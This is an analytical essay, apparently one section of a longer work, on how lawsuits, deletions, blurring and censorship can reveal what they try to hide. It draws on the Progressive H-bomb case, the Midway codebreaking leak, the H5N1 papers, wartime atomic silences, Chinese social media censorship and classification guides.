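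Bethe and Kidder disagreed about whether a foreign weapons scientist would put the two together. Bethe thought this would take a very astute reader, and that the most creative scientists seldom read such magazines. Kidder replied that any country able to build an ordinary atomic bomb could assemble a competent study group to search the fusion literature systematically. The articles, he said, would "excite exceptional interest, since they disclose material stated to be classified". He thought there was no chance that such a group would miss them or fail to understand them. He added that if the secret was as vital as three cabinet secretaries had sworn, Bethe could not also assume that foreign governments would search for it incompetently.

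Kidder had some evidence that scientists abroad had worked it out. A Japanese fusion institute had cited Rudakov in its 1977 annual report and analysed the physics in detail. Livermore's classification officer had written to Washington that November about two leading German fusion researchers, one of whom had described the approach to Kidder and said he knew it was classified. The Germans seemed to be keeping their speculations to themselves under a tacit "gentlemen's agreement". The officer doubted it was wise to wait for others to discuss an idea before admitting Americans knew it.

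Bethe conceded that this letter was relevant, but called what it described "a slow leak rather than a blow-out as the Morland article would constitute". He thought West Germany and Japan had clearly decided against nuclear weapons. He worried about South Africa and Argentina, and somewhat less about India and Brazil, whose scientists might not be quite good enough to find the main idea on their own. Kidder had much less evidence about these countries. He had a card from an Indian nuclear research centre asking for a copy of a scientific article, but Bethe objected that it showed only that Indians were interested in laser fusion.

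### Bethe's question

In his letter of May 1, Kidder considered the objection that Morland's article might interest countries in hydrogen bombs even if they could have worked out the secret themselves. He thought the objection would have had some merit "had not the Government been so quick to validate the contents". Officials had told the world that a man with only an undergraduate degree in economics had discovered the secret, and Kidder thought this should encourage any country to set up its own study group.

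This argument is mostly about motivation. If a competent group was certain to deduce the secret, as Kidder claimed, official confirmation could only save it some time. The more easily foreign scientists could have found the secret themselves, the less the government gave away by vouching for Morland. Bethe agreed that the attention gave any nation an incentive to consider the hydrogen bomb, even if the article never appeared. "But what should our government do?" he asked. If it had to permit the publication of any major military secret for fear of drawing attention to it, he argued, the situation would be intolerable, and Congress would have to make it harder for people like Morland to "discover" secrets.

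Kidder answered that the government should certainly not permit publication if it could show that the information was both "major" and "secret". He doubted that it could show this, and concluded that if it lost the case as a result, "it clearly would have been preferable to permit publication without comment". He also played down the danger, arguing that a country would need a series of nuclear tests, at least one of them large, to get a reliable hydrogen bomb, and would risk sanctions or even military action. These risks mattered far more than Morland's information, he wrote, "particularly since this information cannot be assumed to be reliable". His doubt about its reliability fits poorly with his complaint that officials had validated it, although he also thought that Rosengren's affidavit had exaggerated how closely Morland's design matched American weapons.

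Bethe accepted that a hydrogen bomb took a great deal of work. But he believed in "defense in depth", and wanted to keep the principle secret for as long as feasible as the first line of defense.

Kidder's last letter, dated July 25, made three points. The drawings in Edward Teller's encyclopedia article, which Bethe had called entirely clean, were secret according to the government's own classification guide. The *Science* article cited Rudakov's paper, so it led readers to an explicit description. Bethe had also cited France's long delay in developing a hydrogen bomb as proof that secrecy worked, but the delay might have had political or technical causes. Bethe replied in a short, undated note that he still disagreed about the French, but that on the *Science* and encyclopedia articles, "you are right".

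Kidder takes Bethe's note to mean that he agreed the secret had been public for years. The note can also be read more narrowly, as accepting two corrections about what was in the articles and how officials classified it. In it, Bethe did not withdraw his affidavit or say the lawsuit was a mistake. But he had relied on the difference between scattered hints and Morland's connected account, and both corrections made that difference smaller.

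### When a lawsuit does less harm than silence

The disagreement can be set out as a comparison of expected harms. Suppose that harm is the number of months a foreign weapons programme saves. Let *a* be the saving if the article appears and officials say nothing, *b* the saving if it appears after they have vouched for it in court, and *c* the saving if it never appears but the programme learns what it can from the lawsuit. Let *p* be the probability that a lawsuit keeps the article out of print. Suing does less harm than silence if

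*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *b* < *a*

which, as long as *b* is larger than *c*, is the same as

*p* > (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *c*)

The next table gives three examples with invented figures.

| Reader and secret | Silence (*a*) | Sued but published (*b*) | Sued and suppressed (*c*) | Probability of suppression needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader cannot tell whether the article is right | 6 months | 24 months | 3 months | 86% |
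| The reader can check the article by calculation | 20 months | 24 months | 3 months | 19% |
| The reader can find the secret in libraries once they know it is there | 6 months | 24 months | 8 months | No probability is high enough |

Kidder's remark about losing the case corresponds to setting *p* to zero in the formula, and the remark holds whenever official confirmation has any value to the reader. But officials had to decide in March, before they knew the outcome. Bethe's fear that the article would serve the idea "on a platter" fits the second row, where an unendorsed article does nearly all the damage and even a doubtful lawsuit is worth bringing. Kidder's competent study group fits the third row.

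The lawsuit therefore made most sense if some foreign scientists could recognise the right idea but not come up with it themselves. Warren's example of the French physicists and the chain reaction shows that such people exist. But the government's case made this group smaller. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) points out that he had described one of the three main concepts partly wrongly, so the government had to argue that a stuck foreign designer would see his explanation, easily correct the mistakes and proceed. A designer who could do that might soon have found the idea without Morland.

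A favourable ruling was also not enough to keep the article out of print. Morland recalls that underground copies turned up in places like Australia and Honolulu. By the time the government dropped the case, a peace activist in Honolulu had already sent his copy to a typesetter and planned to hand out the article on the street. Even if officials in March 1979 had thought they had a 50% chance of containing the article, a lawsuit would have been justified in the second row of the table but not in the first.

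The government could have confirmed less by keeping its most specific statements under seal. If this had reduced *b* to 12 months and *c* to 2, the probability needed in the first row would have fallen from 86 to 60 per cent. So Kidder's complaint about validation is a stronger criticism of the public affidavits than of the decision to sue.

The department could have stayed completely silent only until it telephoned the editors to object, because they could then have printed its reaction alongside the article. Before that call, it could have ignored their request to check the article. If readers believed that the department usually acted against accurate articles, its inaction would have made them trust Morland less. Its inaction would not have had this effect under a general policy of silence.

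Bethe's question was about general policy, which the table leaves out. A government that never sued would lose whatever deterrent effect lawsuits have on other writers. Kidder's answer, to sue only over information that is both major and secret, would avoid cases like this one, which he thought was pointless. But any lawsuit the government did bring would then strongly confirm that the information was major and secret.

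Warren came close to addressing this problem in June, when he refused to lift the injunction. He quoted a 1975 appeals court decision that distinguished a reporter's guess from a statement by someone in an official position to know, because readers treat the two differently. Lawyers call the second an official acknowledgment. He concluded that the press articles the defendants had cited were too speculative to have made the secret public. By the same reasoning, the defence secretary's affidavit had made Morland's account more reliable than a reporter's guess, but Warren did not apply the distinction to the government's own statements.

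### Whether the article helped any state

Nobody has shown publicly that the article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb. Morland observes that more than two decades after the case, the only acknowledged thermonuclear powers were the same five as in 1979. He concludes that the government's witnesses were wrong about the danger.

He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the count is weak support for it. India claimed in 1998 to have tested a hydrogen bomb, although many specialists doubt it, and North Korea made the same claim in 2017. Neither claim is evidence that Morland's article helped. A country that had saved a few months by reading it would have no reason to say so, and a count of successful programmes would not include a country that studied it and then gave up. If Kidder was right that tests and sanctions were the main obstacles, the number of thermonuclear powers would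 have stayed about the same whether or not the article was useful.

People who had thought carefully about the article disagreed even about whether publishing it would encourage or discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. George Stanford, one of the Argonne physicists who reviewed the draft, warned Day before the government acted that the article might remove some of the bomb's mystique and so trigger research that would not otherwise have begun. DeVolpi and colleagues report that Day rejected this because he thought the mystique deterred the public from asking questions but did not deter governments. The physicist Freeman Dyson first told Morland that millions of people would suffer because of the article. In a 1984 book, he instead suggested that publication had discouraged the spread of nuclear weapons, since first-rate scientists would find no glory in designing something no longer mysterious.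 His evidence was that the number of nuclear powers had stopped growing at about the same time, but that could have had many other causes.

There is equally little evidence about the weapons reports that officials had mistakenly left on the open shelves at Los Alamos. Warren reviewed the affidavits about who had access to them and could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the information. He wrote that whether the error had compromised the secret was "a matter of conjecture".

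### The Chicago Tribune and the Japanese codes

The American government had faced a similar choice in 1942 over a story that was already in print. On June 7, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known in advance of Japan's plan to attack, and described the Japanese fleet in detail. The Navy knew this because it was reading Japanese coded messages. The story did not mention codes, but it attributed the information to "naval intelligence".

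Prados (2017) uses grand jury records that stayed sealed for more than seventy years to describe what followed. Navy analysts compared the story with a secret dispatch of May 31 and found that the story repeated even the dispatch's mistakes. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had travelled on a transport ship with officers who discussed the dispatch. He said he had copied the ships' names from a note he found on a table. President Roosevelt and his navy secretary, Frank Knox, wanted action against the newspaper.

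William Mitchell, the special prosecutor, advised against prosecution. The Espionage Act required proof of intent to harm the United States, and it covered handing over documents more clearly than passing on information. The wartime censorship code did not forbid newspapers to name enemy ships. A jury might also blame the Navy's careless handling of its messages as much as the newspaper. Mitchell also warned that a trial would expose the codebreaking, and that the extra attention might alert the Japanese if they had not already noticed.

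The government went ahead anyway with a narrower case, and on August 7 Attorney General Francis Biddle announced that a grand jury would hear evidence. Reporters in Washington had known about the matter for weeks but had complied with a request not to write about it. Once it was public, *Time* pointed out that the *Tribune* could not have given away a secret by telling the Japanese where their own ships were, and that the government would not say what the secret was. A careful reader could infer from this that the government was probably worried about exposing how the Navy had learned the ships' positions.

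Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the fleet, then refused to let anyone from naval intelligence testify, because he expected the publicity of a trial to make Japan more likely to discover the truth. The jurors never heard about the codes and refused to indict anyone. King's fear of confirming the secret therefore weakened the prosecution, but it was not the only reason the prosecution failed, because the case had been legally doubtful from the start.

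King had better reasons for silence than the officials of 1979. The article was already out, so a prosecution could punish the newspaper and deter others but could not suppress anything. Confirming the story could also be enough to make the secret useless, because a Japanese officer who learned that the Americans were reading his messages only had to get the codes changed. A foreign scientist who learned that Morland was right still had years of work ahead. But the government timed its silence poorly. Biddle had already drawn attention to the story when King withheld the evidence, so the government suffered some of the harm of a prosecution without much chance of winning it.

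Officials also did not know how large the risk was. The FBI investigated whether Japanese diplomats and businessmen could have read about the affair before they left the United States that June, and found that they had had only very limited access to news. When historians later sued for the records, the government conceded that no interest favoured continued secrecy and opposed the release only on procedural grounds (*Carlson v. United States*, Seventh Circuit, 2016).

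### The bird flu papers

In 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Research groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had made the virus more transmissible between mammals in laboratory experiments and had submitted the papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The board could not forbid publication, so it tried a middle course between a lawsuit and silence. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit details that could allow someone to replicate the experiments.

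Anyone who read the statement learned that a panel of experts believed the results and considered the missing details dangerous. In the hydrogen-bomb case, this kind of confirmation was a side effect that officials should have wanted to avoid. But the board wanted people to know the virus could become more transmissible, because health authorities needed the warning. In Bostrom's terms, it was willing to publish the idea but wanted to withhold the data.

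The board did not start the publicity. Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta that September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, an article on the controversy, recounts that he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and that the press seized on the story before the board made its recommendation. Even if the board had said nothing in December, many people would still have read the papers closely.

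The plan failed mainly because some people needed the details. Health officials in countries with bird flu might have used them to watch for dangerous changes in the virus, so the government promised to set up a secure way to share them. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that the complexity of national and international law made such a system too difficult to create quickly. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), they judged redaction "not viable" for the two papers. Ken Berns, a member of the American board, later said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on".

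The board met again in March to consider revised versions of both papers. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and voted 12 to 6 that Fouchier's should be published after some scientific clarifications. The majority had seen new data and now thought that neither paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could still be misused directly. The government accepted the majority's advice in April, The Scientist reported.

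The board did not cite fear of confirming what was sensitive as a reason for its reversal. Even so, the outcome resembled a lost lawsuit, because the papers were to appear after an official body had publicly called their details dangerous. The majority's new finding partly remedied this, since readers who trusted the board now had reason to think the papers less dangerous. But the board had taken the opposite view three months earlier and had since come under international pressure, so a sceptical reader might have given more weight to its first opinion or to the six dissenters.

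The NSABB concluded that officials should identify risky research before anyone has written a paper about it. That would also make officials less likely to confirm what is sensitive, because fewer outsiders would see them react to a finished text. Bethe similarly wanted to make it harder for people like Morland to discover secrets, but this would have been more difficult to carry out because Morland had worked independently, while the NSABB was dealing with laboratories that depended on government money.

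## Silences, deletions and blurred places that point to what was removed

Officials can also remove information without suing anyone or issuing a statement. A scientist leaves a paper unpublished, a publisher drops a sentence from the next edition, or a mapping company blurs a rooftop. Outsiders see no reaction and can only notice that something they expected is missing.

Readers can notice a silence only if they know what was normally published, and the gap has to be narrower than the subject around it. If a physics journal prints as much as ever about X-rays and crystals during a war but nothing about uranium, readers have reason to wonder about uranium. A journal that shrinks to half its size across all topics suggests only that physicists are busy with other work.

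It also matters how busy the subject was before. Suppose papers on a subject reach a journal independently of one another, at an average rate of *λ* a year. The probability that a whole year passes without one, purely by chance, is

*P*(none) = *e*^(−*λ*)

A subject that averages one paper a year has a 37 per cent chance of producing none in a given year, so an empty year is weak evidence of suppression. The chance falls to 5 per cent for a subject that averages three papers a year, and to less than one in 20,000 for one that averages ten. The calculation for a wartime year should start from a lower expected number. If papers on neighbouring subjects have fallen by 70 per cent, ten expected papers become three, and the chance of an empty year rises to 5 per cent.

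### Flerov and the missing fission papers

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938, and for a while physicists in several countries published freely about it. In the Soviet Union, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged military work on atomic energy and could still point to many recent papers, most of them foreign. But in 1940 American physicists had begun to withhold papers that might have military value.

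In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. Flerov was serving in the Soviet forces in 1942 when he got hold of recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's birthday profile of him, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the country resume its research and build a bomb. The Nuclear Museum records that he also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would later direct the Soviet project.

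Flerov may also have had a more personal reason to notice the silence. Ptak, a bookseller who blogs about the history of science, quotes a claim that the lack of American response to the Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. This is a weak source, and Ptak himself offers a more ordinary explanation, that Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler gave Americans a good reason not to reply.

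People with no special access had noticed the silence earlier. In August 1941 *The New York Times* reported a complaint by John O'Neill, the president of an association of science writers, that "no scientist dares discuss what he is doing". That July, the American editor John W. Campbell had published a magazine article on radioactive weapons, which Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, calls one of many publications to point out that American scientists had stopped talking about fission.

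An observer who reasoned like Flerov in early 1941 would have inferred a large American bomb project before one existed. As Wellerstein explains, the American effort was only getting started in late summer 1941, and Vannevar Bush, who coordinated the country's scientific defence work, was not fully persuaded until the end of that year. The physicists had gone quiet as a precaution, before anyone knew whether a bomb was practical. Their silence was a sign that they were paying attention to the subject, but it was poor evidence that a bomb would work or that a large project existed. There was a large project by the time Flerov wrote, but the journals would have looked much the same to him if the Americans had studied the question and given up.

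The popular story also gives the letter too much credit for the Soviet bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* says that shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported that Britain and the United States were starting massive efforts to build a fission weapon. It says these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. On September 28, 1942, the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, attributes Stalin's small first programme to prodding by his scientists and to intelligence reports. Even the birthday profile says that the army released Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

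Flerov's observation could still have helped to check the spies' reports. A government that receives stolen documents has to consider whether someone planted them. The journals were a separate source, and using them to deceive readers would have required many scientists to stop publishing for years. But no document in these accounts shows that Stalin or his advisers used the letter in this way.

### A sentence missing from the Smyth Report

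In August 1945, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States Army released about a thousand copies of physicist Henry Smyth's official account of how the country had made the atomic bomb. Princeton University Press published an edition with mostly cosmetic changes in September, but somebody had removed a sentence saying that an unforeseen side effect of fission had nearly stopped the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, Washington, from operating. General Groves had considered this a borderline secret while Smyth was writing.

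The Soviets quickly translated the report. In 1948 Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, reviewed the Russian edition and found that it contained the missing sentence word for word, although the translators claimed to have worked mainly from the Princeton text. He concluded that at least one Soviet technical reader had read the report very closely, and that the information about Hanford was "most certainly" compromised.

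The earlier edition allowed an unusually precise comparison, and only one sentence was missing from the later one. A reader who compared the two would learn that, out of a whole book about reactors and factories, American officials had second thoughts about disclosing this problem. The deletion could have made one awkward detail among many a priority for Soviet engineers.

It is plausible that the deletion drew Soviet attention to the sentence, but Kramish's comparison does not prove it. The comparison shows that the translators had the sentence and used it, but they may have preferred the fuller text wherever the editions differed. They could also have found the sentence in the British edition of 1945, which reportedly kept it. There is no evidence that Soviet engineers gave the problem more attention because of the cut. The deletion certainly failed to keep the sentence from them, since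 they already had the first edition.

### The magazine that was supposed to keep printing bombs

*Astounding Science-Fiction*, edited by John W. Campbell, had printed stories about atomic weapons for years. Its March 1944 issue contained "Deadline", by Cleve Cartmill, in which a commando on an Earth-like planet has to destroy an atomic bomb held by a Nazi-like power (Berger 1984). Campbell had supplied the technical background by letter, but had not told Cartmill that wartime censors had asked American editors in June 1943 to avoid atomic subjects.

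An army counter-intelligence agent, Arthur Riley, came to Campbell's office on March 8. *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017), in The New York Review of Science Fiction, describes the investigation that followed. Campbell lectured Riley at length on the public history of atomic energy. In California, another agent recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and had his letter carrier question him about the story. Cartmill boasted that he had needed nobody's help with the science, but handed over Campbell's letters when an agent confronted him.

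An engineer the agents interviewed called the story "childish", while the writer Will Jenkins thought it "quite accurate". Wellerstein finds little truth in its specifics beyond the idea of making a bomb from separated uranium, an idea many people had already had. An intelligence officer at Oak Ridge, one of the secret uranium plants, still considered the story a serious security problem because it gathered scattered public information in one place. Campbell then received a stern letter telling him to comply with the censors' request.

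Campbell later said that he had talked the authorities out of it. The versions vary:

| Date and source | Whom Campbell persuaded | His argument |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945, *The New Yorker* | The Army, in a written reply to a censorship notice | It would look suspicious if the magazine suddenly dropped a subject it had used for years |
| April 1946, a fan magazine | The Army | Suppressing the stories would be a deadly tip-off to the enemy |
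| 1956, a student newspaper | FBI agents, apparently in conversation | Readers would notice the absence of such stories more than their presence |

A forum thread, *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, reproduces the opening of the *New Yorker* piece, which adds that "the Army thought so, too". The fan magazine was *Scientifictionist* (1946). The last version, which Campbell gave to Bingham and Neuman, appears in *Science Fiction Does Not Mean Spaceship Cowboys* (1956). All three accounts probably come from Campbell, so they do not corroborate one another. The *New York Review of Science Fiction* found no record of Campbell's reply to the stern letter, and says that no more atomic war stories appeared over the next year. Wellerstein also says that investigators told Campbell to stop.

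Campbell's argument is reasonable. A long-time reader could have noticed if atomic stories stopped while stories about rockets and robots continued. But the gap would have taken a long time to show. If the magazine had averaged three atomic stories a year (an invented figure), six months would pass without one 22 per cent of the time by chance alone. Several of Campbell's best writers had also left for war work, which gave readers another explanation for any change in what he printed. And the gap was incomplete, because "The Piper's Son", set long after an atomic war, ran in February 1945.

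If Campbell did stop, his prediction seems to have failed, since no evidence has emerged that a German or Japanese reader noticed. *The New York Times* is a similar case on a larger scale. Between Pearl Harbor and 1944, it printed the phrase "uranium atom" only once, in a review of the year 1941, and mentioned a racehorse called Atom Smasher more often than real atom smashers. Someone counting words could have noticed this. But an intelligence service that noticed might have kept quiet, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think nobody did.

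### Blurred bases and blacked-out lines

In a satellite image, a blurred area can be compared directly with the land around it. In *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities*, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists (2018) examined Yandex Maps, a Russian mapping service that had blurred particular places in Israel and Turkey. He found more than 300 blurred buildings, airfields, ports, bunkers and other sites, including Incirlik, a Turkish air base where the United States keeps nuclear bombs. The land around each site was perfectly clear, so Korda argued that the blurring revealed exactly where the sites were and how far they extended. He could also compare many of the blurred patches with clear images from other companies.

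Korda contrasted this with how American companies treated Israel. A 1997 law stopped them from selling images of the country sharper than those commonly available elsewhere, so the whole country looked coarse. Suppose a map divides a country into 10,000 squares, of which 300 contain something military. If the company blurs those 300 and another 30 harmless ones, a searcher has only 330 squares to examine, and about nine in ten contain something military. If it makes every square coarse, the searcher has to examine all 10,000, of which only 3 in 100 do. But farmers, rescue workers and archaeologists then have to use the coarse images too.

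Anybody could easily check the finding by opening the map. It is less clear how much harm the blurring did. A foreign army with its own satellites probably already knew about most of the sites. Amateurs, journalists and small armed groups gained the most, because they could not otherwise have searched two countries.

Black bars in a text work similarly when a reader can find another copy. Meduza's *Russian publisher blacks out mention of Stalin and Hitler* (2026) describes a new Russian edition of *The Rat*, a novel by the German writer Günter Grass. In the original, a sentence about Polish history runs "until a certain Hitler and a certain Stalin devoured all of Poland". A video posted by an online shop's customer shows the two names and the words around them blacked out, with a footnote about the fragment. If the publisher had deleted the phrase without leaving a gap, only someone comparing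 editions would have noticed. The bar showed every reader where words were missing, and they could be found in an older copy of the book.

Readers learned from the cut which phrase the publisher thought too risky to print, but nothing new about 1939. The publisher was probably worried about a Russian law that, since 2021, has forbidden people to equate the Soviet Union's role in the war with Nazi Germany's. It may have been more cautious than any official would have required, so the cut is only indirect evidence of what the government objects to.

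Government archives produce comparisons of this kind by accident, when two reviewers release the same document at different times. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified records, printed several pairs side by side in *Dubious Secrets* (2003). One was a 1975 Defense Intelligence Agency profile of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Together, the two releases show that one reviewer had treated details such as Pinochet's taste for scotch and pisco sours as secret.

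Suppose two reviewers independently withhold a fifth of a document's passages each. They will both withhold about 4 per cent of the passages, so a reader with both copies can read the other 96 per cent. The reader can also identify the 32 per cent that only one reviewer withheld. Real reviewers agree more often than this, at least about serious secrets, so more stays hidden.

But frequent disagreement also suggests that reviewers are not very selective. If they remove a mention of a dictator's drinking habits as readily as the name of a source, a reader can learn much less from a black bar than from the missing page numbers in Postol's affidavit.

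### What deleted posts reveal about Chinese censors

To learn how reliably outsiders can work out a censor's aims from what is missing, researchers need many deletions rather than single cases, and a record of what existed beforehand. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected both for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). Their computers downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services soon after publication, before censors could delete them, and later checked each address to see whether the post was still there.

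Censors deleted about 13 per cent of the posts, which covered 85 topics in the first half of 2011. King and his colleagues found that harsh criticism of the government was no more likely to be deleted than praise, although many scholars had assumed that the censors' main aim was to silence criticism. The researchers identified 87 bursts of discussion and compared the deletion rate during each burst with the usual rate for its topic. The rate rose sharply when the subject was an event that might bring people together offline, such as a protest, whether a post supported or opposed the government. Censors also deleted pornography and criticism of themselves at high rates.

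After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011, a false rumour spread in China that iodised salt protected people against radiation, and shoppers emptied the shelves. Censors deleted posts about the rumour because crowds were forming, and salt became one of the most heavily censored subjects. Anyone who read the deletions as confirmation of the rumour would have been misled, because the censors targeted subjects that brought people together, with almost no regard for whether the posts were true.

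Observation alone could not rule out that deleted posts differed from the others in some way the researchers had not measured. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the same three therefore ran an experiment. They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, randomly varying whether each post concerned an event with potential for collective action and whether it took the government's side. They also set up a social media site in China, bought the same censorship software that other companies used and asked the supplier's customer support how to run it. The experiment supported their earlier conclusion. It also showed that many sites used crude keyword filters to hold posts for review before anyone could see them. Studying only the deletion of published posts misses the posts that these filters stop.

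Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) challenged the conclusion about criticism in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. They pointed out that many of the critical posts in the 2011 data concerned policies on which the government had asked the public to comment. When they accounted for these campaigns, criticism looked less safe. If they are right, the first study measured the gaps accurately but misread part of the baseline, because officials had invited some of the surviving criticism.

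King and his colleagues also checked whether deletion rates changed before the government acted. The deletion rate for posts about the artist Ai Weiwei departed from its earlier trend in the days before police arrested him in April 2011. This suggests that censors had instructions about a coming event and revealed it by acting on them early. But the researchers examined the data already knowing whom police had arrested. Someone watching thousands of names at the time would have seen many rises and falls that no government action followed.

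Lists of forbidden words allow a more direct comparison. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied two platforms during the first weeks of Covid-19. The live-streaming app YY stores its list on users' devices, so researchers who save each version can see which words are new. *Censored Contagion* (2020), by Lotus Ruan, Jeffrey Knockel and Masashi Crete-Nishihata, reports that YY added 45 terms about the outbreak on December 31, 2019, including phrases for an unknown pneumonia in Wuhan and for the city's seafood market. The messaging app WeChat keeps its list on its own servers, so the group sent passages from news articles between test accounts and recorded which failed to arrive. It found 516 blocked combinations of words between January 1 and February 15, 2020, some critical of leaders and others neutral references to official policy.

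The number for WeChat is a minimum, because the researchers could find only combinations that occurred in the articles they tried. YY's December list is limited evidence about the disease itself, though it is more striking because the company was treating the disease as sensitive before most of the world had heard of it. Chinese companies write much of their own lists, under threat of punishment if they let too much through, and YY's staff had no special knowledge of virology. Health officials in Wuhan publicly announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on the same day. Citizen Lab published its findings in March, when it was already obvious that the outbreak mattered.

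### A block that taught people to climb the wall

While these studies show what trained observers can infer, *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018), examines what ordinary users do. China blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram at the end of September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts tracked millions of actions by social media users before and after the block, and found that it led millions of people in China to obtain virtual private networks, which route a connection through another country. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Although they had shown little interest in politics before, they began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia, follow Chinese activists and discuss the Hong Kong protests.

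The block backfired because so many people were in the habit of using Instagram every day. They noticed the block within hours, and most wanted to see their friends' pictures again. The tool they acquired to do this also led them to material they had not looked for. This differs from an attention signal, because the new users did not infer that the protests were important from the fact that officials had hidden them. If China had kept Instagram out from the start, people would not have formed the habit and probably would not have rushed to get the tool.

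In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. They knew that China censored the internet, but this evidently did not make any particular missing story seem worth finding. When the researchers encouraged some of them to read such news for a time, however, those students kept reading it afterwards and their beliefs changed substantially.

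### Suppression that passed unnoticed

Suppression that nobody notices does not become a famous case like *Spycatcher*. In April 1945, the Superman newspaper strip showed its hero surviving a blast from an atom smasher. Wartime censors asked the publishers to drop atomic energy, and the publishers cancelled a new series of strips in production. The last reference to the machine ran on April 23, and the next day's strip moved to another part of the campus. Comic strips change scene all the time, so readers could not tell that any had been cancelled. The public learned of the censorship from *Newsweek* after the war.

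Some anecdotes about people noticing secret work are also doubtful. Science fiction fans have long said that Campbell discovered the bomb project during the war because so many subscribers changed their address to Los Alamos. *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers* records an unsuccessful search for the story's source. Laboratory staff received their mail at a box number in Santa Fe, so their new addresses would not have mentioned Los Alamos. A writer working on a book about Campbell told one contributor that he thought the story apocryphal. Campbell did have many readers at Oak Ridge, which may be how the story began.

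Famous cases can make suppression seem to backfire far more often than it does. Suppose officials suppress 1,000 items, outsiders notice 20 of them, and the suppression draws extra attention to 15 of those 20. Someone who counts only the known cases will find that suppression backfires 75 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 1.5 per cent.

King and his colleagues avoided part of this problem by saving posts before they knew which ones would disappear, so they could count the deletions nobody complained about. Historians have to wait for the censors' own files. The Superman case is known partly because the wartime Office of Censorship kept records that the United States later opened. Those records are biased toward items the censors noticed. In September 1944 the staff of the bomb project listed 77 violations of the rules on atomic news, but nobody could list the articles that editors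 had quietly decided not to commission.

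## Why guides to what is secret are themselves secret

Editors could follow the wartime request about atomic news only because the censors had told them which subjects to avoid. Officials who review documents need far more detailed instructions, or one reviewer will cut a detail, such as a dictator's taste in drink, that another lets through. In the United States, they get these instructions from classification guides, which list items of information and the secrecy level of each. Many of these guides are secret too. A foreign government would learn a great deal from reading one, but so would a magazine writer trying to stay within the law.

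### How a guide works

NASA's handbook on the subject describes two kinds of official. An original classification authority decides what needs protection and personally approves the guide. Derivative classifiers then apply those decisions to particular documents. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002), a multivolume work for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, treats the principles of classification separately from the preparation of guides. The volume on principles, which FAS hosts, divides the original decision into whether to classify the information, at what level, and for how long. An entry in a guide records the answers. The entries below are for an invented aircraft.

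| Topic | Information | Level | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | The fact that the ministry is developing a new aircraft | Unclassified | None |
| 2.2 | The aircraft's maximum range | Secret | 15 years |
| 2.3 | The fact that the aircraft can land on water | Secret | 15 years |
| 2.4 | The fact that the aircraft flies from the northern airfield | Confidential | Until the ministry announces it |

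When a classifier finds the northern airfield mentioned in a maintenance schedule for the aircraft, they look up topic 2.4 and mark the page Confidential. They don't need to know why the airfield matters.

Topic 2.2 reveals almost nothing, because every aircraft has a maximum range and the entry omits the figure, but Topic 2.3 reveals the whole secret. The author could reword Topic 2.3 as "information on where the aircraft can land", which would hide the water landings from an outsider. But a classifier who did not know about them either would have to classify every mention of a runway, or might clear a photograph that showed the floats.

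Even an entry about a quantity can hint at the value if it includes a threshold. If an aircraft's range is Secret only above 3,000 kilometres, a reader will suspect that the real range exceeds that, since there would be little reason to protect a range the aircraft does not have.

For national security information outside the nuclear field, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010) requires a classification guide to state precisely which elements need protection. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5200.1-H* (1999) instructs authors to determine the state of the art and identify what gives an advantage before they choose specific items to classify. Besides the facts in it, a finished guide therefore reveals which facts officials consider valuable, with the most valuable at the highest classification level. An engineer who stole it would know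 what to work on first.

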